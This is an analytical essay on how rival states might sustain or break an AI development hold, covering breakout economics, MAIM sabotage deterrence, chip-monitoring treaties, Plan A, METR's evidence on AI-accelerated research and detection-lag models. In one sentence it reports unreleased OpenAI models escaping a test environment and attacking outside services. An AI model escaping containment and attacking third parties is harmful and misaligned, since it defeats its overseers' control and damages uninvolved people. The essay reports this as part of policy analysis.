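A leader might not need to attack anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers dominance through economic growth alone. Countries that grow at the same steady percentage keep the same relative sizes. But if AI can do all work, a country can turn output into more AI workers, who produce more output, and growth may keep accelerating. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

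Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. A larger economy then grows faster, so the gap widens even though both follow the same rule.

Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%. At a certain date, the equation gives the larger bloc infinite output, which no real economy could reach. The larger bloc's share is 67% halfway to that date, 86% after 90% of the time and 98% after 99% of it, so most of the change comes late and very quickly.

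The leader needs more than half of world output at the start, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about 25%. Forethought estimates that the US share would reach about 70% if AI raised it as dramatically as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

The objection Forethought finds most convincing is again that followers can copy the leader. American companies would have cheap AI labour, but most of the world's factories and workers are abroad, so the companies would profit by putting their AI to work there. For example, superintelligent AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, which would bring the technology to Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block many of its own companies' most profitable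 sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. An alliance that already restricts exports of AI chips might make that effort against China.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models when a temporary AI lead fades and when it reinforces itself. In the model, a leader and a follower differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months. After that, copying tends to close the gaps, while learning from use and reinvested profits tend to widen them. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, drawing the model's parameters from very wide ranges because nobody knows their true values.

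In about 20% of the runs, the follower was on course to catch up. In 39–62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader was at least 100 times richer after 20 years. In the rest, the gap was growing, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer by then. About 96% of the hundredfold leads involved something like an intelligence explosion, in which the technological gap grew faster as it widened.

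These percentages show how much of the range Sytsma chose to explore leads to each outcome, not how likely each outcome is. The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labour and never escapes control. A longer head start made the hundredfold leads more common but barely changed how often the follower caught up. Whether a lead lasts therefore seems to depend more on how fast technology spreads and how strongly AI improves itself than on how far ahead the leader starts.

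A leader 100 times richer than a nuclear-armed rival might still be unable to rule it. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, as Winter-Levy observes, and have had little success in making it do what they want. But a leader 100 times richer would have little to fear from its rival's sanctions, and the rival could hardly threaten to win a renewed race. The leader could therefore escape most of the punishment for a breakout without conquering anyone. So even if nuclear deterrence survives, retaliation works only if the victim remains strong enough to do harm that the leader would notice.

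### If the victim recovers

A decisive lead may still be temporary, and if the victim eventually recovers, a breakout only delays the punishment. In the earlier example with a 50% chance of success, 20 rounds of dominance were enough to tempt a government with δ = 0.95 but not one with δ = 0.99. If dominance lasts n rounds instead, with the same payoffs, breaking out is worthwhile if

9pδ(1 − δⁿ) ≥ 4δ − 2.

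Here p is the chance of reaching dominance, whether or not it lasts. The table shows the smallest whole number of rounds that makes a breakout worthwhile.

| Discount factor (δ) | Success is certain (p = 1) | Success has a 50% chance (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 1 round | 2 rounds |
| 0.90 | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
| 0.95 | 5 rounds | 11 rounds |
| 0.99 | 25 rounds | 58 rounds |

If a round is a year, a government with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 would cheat for three years of certain dominance, even knowing it would be punished forever afterwards. Sceptics therefore need to show that rivals would catch up within a few years, not just eventually. A later punishment would not deter most governments, whose leaders may not expect to be in office when it arrives.

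A harsher punishment strengthens deterrence. If the victim cut all economic ties when it recovered, leaving both sides with −2 per round, a government with δ = 0.95 would need 11 rounds of certain dominance instead of 5. This threat still works only if the victim recovers with enough trade and industry that losing those ties would hurt the other side.

For an extremely patient government, only the chance of permanent dominance matters, and the threat of punishment still fails if that chance is above about 22%. If getting far enough ahead, converting the lead into power, disarming the rival and staying ahead each had a 60% chance of success, given success in the earlier steps, the chance of completing all four would be 13%, and the threat would hold. At 70% each, it would be 24%, and the threat would fail. The steps are linked, because AI that was good enough to design new weapons might well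 be good at finding submarines and protecting secrets, so someone who doubts every step can still have to accept a fairly high chance that all of them succeed.

The leader can also affect how long its dominance lasts. The United States didn't try to disarm the Soviet Union by force while it alone had nuclear weapons, and so lost its monopoly. A government that had just broken a hold, and expected its victim to retaliate after recovering, would have a stronger reason to attack while it was still ahead and make sure the victim never recovered, if it thought an attack could succeed. Arbel and Tokson call an unprovoked attack of this kind a moral abomination, and it might well start a nuclear war.

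## The case for acting before a breakout is complete

A government might accept that it could do nothing about a rival that had won permanent dominance, and still expect to restrain that rival before then. It would have to stop the breakout while the rival was still weak enough to be stopped.

### The timing condition

Suppose the United States breaks out and needs a time B to get so far ahead that China can no longer interfere. China first has to find out, which takes the detection lag, L. Its leaders then need a time C to decide what to do, and its agencies or armed forces need a time A to do it. China can stop the breakout only if

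L + C + A < B.

If the breakout needs 12 months, and China takes four months to notice it, three to decide and two to act, China has three months to spare. If faster automated research shortens the breakout to eight months, the same response comes a month late. The breakout may also end well before the United States could dominate anyone, because it ends once the United States can protect its project from anything China might do.

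Neither side knows these times in advance, so what matters is the chance, s, that China acts in time and succeeds. If an undisturbed breakout would bring permanent dominance with probability q, then

p = q(1−s).

In the running example, the threat of racing forever deters a very patient country only if p, the chance that its breakout succeeds, is below 2/9. If an undisturbed breakout would succeed half the time (q = 0.5), China therefore needs a better than 56% chance of stopping it. Even if an undisturbed breakout were certain to succeed, a 78% chance of stopping it would be enough.

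Punishment after a failed breakout leaves the state that tried it worse off, while preventive action makes the breakout more likely to fail. A threat of preventive action can also be more credible, because China would still have its weapons, spies and trade, and would be acting to save itself. But prevention may not leave a government time to wait for clear evidence, as punishment does. A government that acts on weak evidence may attack a rival that was keeping its promise.

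### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. They predicted that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the plan against its critics.

The case for acting early assumes that sole access to superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and that rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully. But they could disrupt a project to build it, because advanced AI depends on enormous data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with weak security. A state that expects sabotage may therefore decide that a bid for dominance is not worth making.

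MAIM includes an escalation ladder that starts with covert interference in a rival's AI project and rises, if the rival carries on, to open attacks and then to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The early steps show that a state is serious and give its rival chances to back down. They also take time, which adds to C and A in the timing condition, so a state might have to skip them in a fast breakout.

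The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the parallel mainly as a teaching aid. They write that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation" and that American action against Iran's nuclear programme is a closer comparison. Sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who carried it out, because a project that will probably fail is unattractive. They also argue that MAIM has to meet a lower standard than nuclear deterrence, since it only has to work for some years, until states can move to a system that is more stable and easier to verify.

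### Knowing when to act

A nuclear attack is an unmistakable signal to respond. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that this clear red line helps make nuclear deterrence work, and doubts that AI has an equivalent. MAIM's supporters suggest fully automated AI research as the red line.

David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence. Three conditions concern red lines. A rival must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, others must be able to see when it does, and everyone must know where the line is.

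Abecassis thinks automated research fails as a red line because it comes so late. The step from acceptable uses, such as AI that writes software, to a decisive advantage might be very short. AI also takes over research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps each too small to justify an attack. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model can do, and a foreign government has to guess from outside. MAIM's supporters hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

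Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO countries. These examples are only partly reassuring, because everyone would notice a power grid failure or a jet crossing a border, while a state might not notice a breakout at all. Hendrycks and Khoja also think there would be enough time to respond, because they expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence. Abecassis worries that there would be too little time.

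### Whether sabotage stops a breakout or only delays it

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival wreck it, so it may as well try. The running example supports this objection if China only stops the breakout. Suppose China catches the attempt before the United States gains any head start, and both then return to the hold. The United States has lost almost nothing, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile, and it can try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 40%.

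Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state. In tabletop exercises he describes, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. He had not yet seen an exercise in which sabotage or even military strikes halted AI development. A few games are weak evidence about real governments, but they match his conclusion that MAIM would have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

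Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that expected sabotage would have to divert money and effort from AI to protection. If it protected its data centres heavily and refused to negotiate, rivals would also know what it intended and could justify stronger measures. In the timing condition, delay makes B longer, but this helps only if the other side uses the extra time to catch up, negotiate or interfere again.

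A state could also hide its project, move it to protected sites or spread it over many places. Delaney accepts this but notes that AI computing is still very centralised, and that dispersing it would take long enough for a rival to narrow the gap. If protection eventually works, though, MAIM gives a state that plans to break out a reason to invest in protection first. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree to limit such protection. *To MAIM or not to MAIM* instead recommends making AI systems harder to destroy, on the grounds that MAIM is unrealistic.

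### The risk of war

China might see a breakout clearly and still hesitate to attack a nuclear power. Suppose the breakout has a 50% chance of success. If China does nothing, it gets 0 per round under American dominance or 1 per round in a continuing race, for an average of 0.5. If it acts, assume that it always stops the breakout but may start a war, which it values at −10 per round. China should then act only if the risk of war is below about 5% when both sides go back to racing afterward, or 19% when they return to the hold. If China values life under American dominance at −10 instead of 0, these limits rise to 50% and 58%.

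So China is more willing to intervene if the hold can resume afterwards. But the easier it is to resume the hold, the less the United States has to fear from being caught.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. States that cannot see what a rival is doing might attack too early, and a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war to falling behind. They argue that agreed escalation ladders and better inspection would make such attacks less likely. This is a fair reply if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but it is less convincing if the alternative is a hold that both sides already trust, because preparations for sabotage could then look like preparations for war.

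Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three premises, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Together these make it about 25% likely that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more.

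The first two premises imply a 42% chance that China acts with substantial effect. Even if every such action stopped the breakout completely, p in the running example would be 29% at q = 0.5, which is too high to deter a patient country. Delaney's estimates are personal judgements, and he expects China to pay much more attention to AI in the coming years. He also thinks the United States would be more willing to back down if China offered to restrain its own AI, which would make the threat part of a bargain.

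### Moving the red line back

Abecassis would draw the red line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could then see a violation sooner, when the cheater had more work left to complete a breakout. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) sets out a treaty on these lines, to be led by the United States and China.

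The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover a run of that size. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would check their use. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

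The treaty would also restrict research. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a developer could match a model trained at the upper limit with an unmonitored training run below the lower limit. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban work that advances general AI, and use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it.

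If inspectors found a violation, the other parties would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project. The treaty therefore still relies on preventive action, but is meant to provide more warning. One objection is that B could be short because the treaty lets countries keep their existing chips. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a breakout might take a decade or more, but the world would also lose many safe uses of AI. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips and are optimistic that good verification and the will to enforce the rules would be enough.

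They acknowledge that a secret state project might succeed anyway, and that there was no political will for such a treaty when they wrote. Their limits on training also assume that no AI can yet do much of the work of AI research. Once one can, inspectors also have to control how people use existing models. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a treaty may need these more intrusive controls.

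### The first defector's head start

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask which kind of agreement would be hardest to break. They study AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove to outsiders what work the chip has done and could also make the chip refuse forbidden work.

In their model, two rival blocs can keep an agreement that is worth 1 to each. If either defects, they race until one of them wins or a catastrophe ruins both. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Let U be the value of winning, c the chance of catastrophe, and f the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Neither side gains by defecting if

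U(1−c)f < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. Two equal rivals would each have a 50% chance if they started racing together, so the agreement can survive a head start that adds less than 24 percentage points. Aarne and Petrie conclude that, other things being equal, the most stable agreement is the one in which defecting first adds the least to a side's chance of winning.

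This favours chips that only report what they do, though they might look weaker than chips that automatically enforce the rules. Automatic enforcement prevents either side from simply walking away, but a state that secretly finds a way around the controls can race while its rival's chips are still locked. With reporting alone, the rival can abandon the agreement as soon as it detects a violation, which keeps f closer to 50%. Aarne and Petrie would prefer automatic enforcement if breaking the rules for a few hours could be decisive, which they consider implausible at present. They also warn that an agreement based only on reporting could collapse very suddenly, since both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready to use.

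The result depends heavily on the value of winning. At U = 2, the chance of catastrophe has to be about a third to give roughly the same limit on f. In the running example, permanent dominance is worth 10 per round and the hold 3, so U is about 3.3. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, f would then have to be below a third, and even a race with no head start would be tempting. Removing the head start would make the agreement stable only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 40%. The threshold is this high partly because every race in the paper's model ends in victory or catastrophe, whereas a failed breakout in the running example leaves both sides racing for 1 each. If rivals expect a stalemate, shrinking the head start does much more to keep the hold stable.

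Aarne and Petrie also describe a milder variant of MAIM, in which each bloc can switch off much of the other's AI computing by withholding a digital licence. This would make A very short without an attack on either bloc's territory. The lagging bloc could threaten a shutdown to demand that the leader slow down or share its technology.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, recommends a more ambitious way to keep rivals evenly matched. It presents the plan as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

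The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and searches for large data centres, and move them to sites that the other side can audit. By the plan's estimate, this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. A hidden project with all the remaining chips would have about one sixty-sixth as much computing power as the monitored sites. By the plan's calculations, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so B in the timing condition would be over ten years for a secret breakout.

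Scher and colleagues stress that danger depends on the number of hidden chips as well as their share of the total. The number matters especially under a strict hold, because a secret project can overtake everyone else just by passing a fixed level. Under Plan A, the permitted level rises at the same rate for both countries, so a secret project has to overtake monitored projects that are also improving. Starting in the mid-2030s, though, the countries hold AI at the level of the best human experts for about ten years, and a secret project could catch up during that time.

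The covert-project estimate is also uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team still has "substantial uncertainty" about its modelling.

Plan A proposes a separate response to an open breakout. Each side would build new data centres where the other could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction. If a country seized its data centres to race ahead, it could lose them almost at once, which would lower p much as a successful MAIM attack would.

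Equal AI might not keep the United States and China level. Alexander notes that if AI made the American economy grow by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America would gain a ninefold economic advantage in ten years. Plan A therefore confines the fastest growth to special economic zones that all parties can monitor, which makes the agreement far more intrusive than a limit on training.

### Whether rivals would agree to it

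Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring cannot settle how much power each country should have. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, so Washington would probably refuse. If the deal instead preserved the American lead, China would see it as containment. He also notes that much of the verification technology does not exist yet, and that data centres designed to be easy to destroy could tempt someone to strike first during a false alarm.

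Friedman reports that the people who wrote Plan A individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The risk of collapse matters for a hold because it lowers δ. If the 48% were spread evenly over ten years, the risk would be about 6% a year, enough to reduce a δ of 0.95 to about 0.89.

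*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds that the AI 2040 plan gives countries no option between arguing and destroying each other's computers. If American regulators think a new training method is dangerous and Chinese regulators disagree, the plan leaves their presidents to bargain and threaten. A country that depended less on AI might also destroy everyone's computing power to gain an unrelated advantage. And China may not think it needs a deal, since it is only months behind in AI and leads in many kinds of manufacturing.

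One of the plan's authors replied that openness and the ability to destroy each other's computers would still be better than the present situation, even if governments had to handle disputes case by case. The author accepted that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but thought the United States would then have more. That seems right, because whichever side fears losing the race gains most from keeping it level, but the plan still lacks a procedure for handling disputes.

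Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now favours a smaller first step, in which the United States regulates its own companies and then invites China to do the same. He expects an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

### After a caught breakout

If China stops an American breakout early, both countries can still hold, race, trade or refuse to trade. The game has not entered an absorbing state, so the threat of future punishment works again, though how well depends on what happens after the breakout is stopped. The table assumes that a breakout gives the cheater the usual payoff of 5 in the first round, that δ is 0.9, and that an undisturbed breakout would have a 50% chance of success.

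| What follows a caught breakout | Highest p at which the threat deters | How often the rival must stop a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| **Two rounds of racing, then a new hold** | 2% | 96% |
| **Ten rounds of racing, then a new hold** | 13% | 74% |
| **Racing forever** | 20% | 60% |

Rivals who want to forgive each other therefore need much better prevention than rivals prepared to race forever. Faster detection also reduces the cheater's gain, because a breakout that ends within weeks earns much less than 5. If it earned no more than an ordinary round of the hold, two rounds of racing would deter it for any p up to about 5%.

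Aarne and Petrie suggest that a cheater could win back trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. This resembles the earlier punishment in which the cheater held while the victim raced, and has the same weakness, because a cheater that had already gained a large advantage from its violation could refuse. Its rival would also have to wonder whether there were other secret data centres.

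A new hold would not fully restore the old one, either. China might destroy or confiscate the chips the United States had used, but it could not make American researchers forget what they had learned. A second breakout could start from that knowledge, so B would probably be shorter.

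## How fast a breakout would be and how soon rivals would notice

A rival can stop a breakout only if it notices, decides and acts before the cheater is out of reach. During 2026, evidence accumulated on how fast AI research is speeding up, most of it from inside one company, Anthropic. There is much less evidence on how soon a rival government would notice a breakout.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

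METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

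The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean part of the company's apparent speed-up is not real. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

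METR also tracks time horizons, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If a country broke out of a hold at that level and kept to the same trend, and a rival took nine months to detect and stop the breakout, the country's models would by then have a horizon of about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

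These tasks have answers that a computer can check, which also makes it easier to train models on them. Models do worse when the work calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Progress in a breakout might therefore be fast on coding and slower on deciding what to try next. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

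Anthropic's own threshold for this kind of acceleration is AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026 the company announced that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had written in its document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model probably did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about where the research is heading and the second is about a single model.

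Suppose, purely for illustration, that a decisive lead takes four years of progress at the 2024–25 pace. A breakout from a hold would then take about three years at 1.3 times that pace, two years at twice the pace and 16 months at three times. The nine-month response from the earlier example would be fast enough in all three cases. It would come too late only if progress ran at more than about 5.3 times the 2024–25 pace, and METR has measured nothing close to that. But METR studied a company where people still chose most of the research directions, and a government breaking out of a hold would probably try to automate those choices too.

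### Whether software alone could carry a breakout

A country that broke a hold could start improving its algorithms immediately, but new chips would take much longer. How far it could get with better algorithms alone depends on whether better software speeds up research more than the remaining problems slow it down.

Suppose the first doubling in software quality takes a year, and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and the first ten take under four years. If every doubling needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the first ten take 33 years. In this example, doublings get faster if the multiple is below 2 and slower if it is above 2, and it is not clear which is true of AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*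 mentions economic models in which automation compresses many years of progress into months.

The main counter-argument is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. If experiments take up a quarter of the time a project needs, and nothing can shorten them, then even infinitely fast AI researchers could make the project only four times as fast. The four-year lead would take a year, and a nine-month response would still be in time. If experiments take up only a tenth of the time, the project could go up to ten times as fast, and the four years could shrink to just under five months.

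Thomas Kwa applies similar reasoning to coding at Anthropic, though others at METR dispute his conclusions. If researchers spent half their time on work other than coding, and neither kind of work could replace the other, even instant coding could at most double their output.

Bottlenecks like these may be less strict than assumed in the arithmetic, because better researchers can choose more informative experiments or learn the same thing from smaller ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic. This is some evidence against an early limit, but a bottleneck that limits progress to four or five times the old pace could be hard to detect while progress is only twice as fast.

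Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated differ by several years. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's findings could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated 2028, and a simple METR forecast has AI automating over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If the early dates are right, rivals might have to negotiate a hold when a breakout would already take only months.

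### What a rival could see

Anthropic's acceleration is a rough test of how well outsiders can detect a change of pace. METR dates its start to October 2025. IFP found that, as of August 2026, independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. If METR is right, one of the best public measures did not show ten months of faster progress at a leading company, even though the company was not hiding its models and sold many of them.

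Anthropic's public statements were only somewhat more informative. In a public report in August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential version in which Anthropic was less sure and called a speed-up of more than a factor of two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

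METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. An evaluator who saw something alarming could presumably report it much faster. But METR had Anthropic's cooperation and access to private data, and a rival government would have neither.

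Secrecy is also a problem even when everyone is honest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers move faster, though METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk. A hold would face the same difficulty, because the best evidence that the United States was keeping its promise might also help China break out.

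Outsiders can normally test only released models, while companies use newer ones internally. IFP warns that automated research could widen this gap. A government in the middle of a breakout would not need to release its models at all. Internal models can also affect outsiders before they have tested them. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face.

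Large data centres are much harder to hide than models, since satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. But the same chips can serve customers or run forbidden research, and the building looks the same from above either way. A country could start a breakout by switching chips from customers to research, without building anything. IFP wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI computing without the other side's help, and wants industry and government to build a demonstration data centre that outsiders can fully verify. These priorities suggest that good monitoring and verification tools don't exist yet.

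AI systems can improve without new chips or a new model. In *Import AI 468*, Clark describes how the startup Intology changed the software around Anthropic's Opus 5 model and raised its score from 34.1% to 44.7% on a test of improving other AI models. Only someone with access to the project could have foreseen this gain.

This is the case for embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within an AI company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic has begun working with them, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes requiring them by law. It also proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These limits would give evaluators something definite to check. However, an American evaluator at Anthropic would tell the US government nothing about a Chinese laboratory, and the Chinese government might not believe the evaluator's report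 on an American one.

### How long a lag pacing can survive

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how much secrecy an arrangement between two firms can tolerate when the firms can keep pace with a rising safety threshold. A firm's internal progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a fixed lag L, and only deployed models produce profits or danger. Each firm keeps to the safe speed g as long as everything it sees is consistent with its rival doing the same. Otherwise, it races forever.

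A cheater can therefore race for a time L before its rival responds. By then it has a lead of (1−g)L, which it keeps because both firms race at the same speed afterwards. With a constant hazard λ, cheating is worth

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r−α+βg+λ)s) ds + e^(β(1−g)L) × ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r−α+β+λ)s) ds,

where r is the discount rate. The first integral covers profits before the rival finds out, and the second covers profits afterwards. Pacing forever is worth P(0) = 1/(r − g(α−β)).

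Proposition 4 has the same two cutoffs as the model without a lag. Below the lower cutoff, firms cannot sustain pacing however short the lag is, and at or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it at any lag. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the lag L is no longer than L*, the lag at which B(L*) = P(0).

Take the earlier numbers, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a hazard of 0.7. Pacing is worth 0.4, and cheating is worth

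B(L) = 0.4545 − 0.0842e^(−2.2L).

This is 0.37 with no lag and rises towards 0.45 as the lag grows. It reaches 0.4 at L* ≈ 0.20. The cheater's lead at that point would raise its profits by only about 10% compared with an even race, but that is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, which multiplies profits by about 2.7 if both firms gain it. If this takes a year, L* is about ten weeks. But the discount rate r is also measured per unit of time, so a firm would then value next year's profits at only 5% of this year's. If it takes five years, L* is about a year and the firm would value next year's profits at 55% of this year's. The firm would still be impatient, but this is more believable.

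| Hazard per unit of time | Longest lag (L*) | The same lag if one unit is five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 5 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 21 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 37 months |
| 1.0 or more | No limit | No limit |

The figures in months are too uncertain to guide policy, but the table shows that the tolerable lag depends heavily on the hazard firms perceive. Firms that see a hazard just above the lower cutoff need almost immediate detection. The tolerable lag would also be shorter if a lead could grow through an intelligence explosion or let the cheater eliminate its rival, but the model allows neither. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators such as METR to shorten the detection lag L, since firms could then respond to each other's internal progress before deployment.

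### Who stops first

Slow detection can also prevent rivals from starting a hold. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, which is irreversible. The danger depends on how advanced the leading firm is and ends only when both have stopped, after which each keeps earning profits from the technology it has. If only one stops, the danger continues and the other firm's progress reduces the profits of the firm that stopped.

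If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the technology advances only a limited distance. It goes no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if it expected its rival's technology to stay at the current level. At that point, the percentage gain in profit from a little more progress no longer exceeds the hazard, and a firm that stops knows its rival will see it and stop too. The technology goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, because the last firm still developing has at least as much to gain from progress as a monopolist.

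In one example, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology at a rate of 0.3. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firms always split the prize evenly, both limits are 1.0 units of progress. If a firm that is one unit ahead takes 73%, the lower limit rises to 1.9 and the upper limit to 3.5. At the upper limit, the firms then accept a hazard of 0.8, compared with 0.3 under an even split.

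Suppose there is a random delay before each firm learns that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground during the delay and remains exposed to disaster. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a hazard of 1, so that disaster comes after one unit of time spent racing, on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. Racing forever is then worth 1.18 times current profit to each firm, stopping beside a rival that never stops is worth 0.74 times, and stopping together is worth 10 times. Stopping together is worth so much more than racing that a firm gains by stopping first even if its rival takes nearly 15 units of time on average to notice.

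If detection is faster than that, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each would rather stop second, so they may keep racing for a while, hoping the other stops first. A firm gains less by continuing to race when detection is faster. When detection is fast enough, the extra racing lasts about as long as the average detection lag.

The outlook is worse if each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, whatever it sees. The firms can then stop in two ways, and faster detection affects each way differently.

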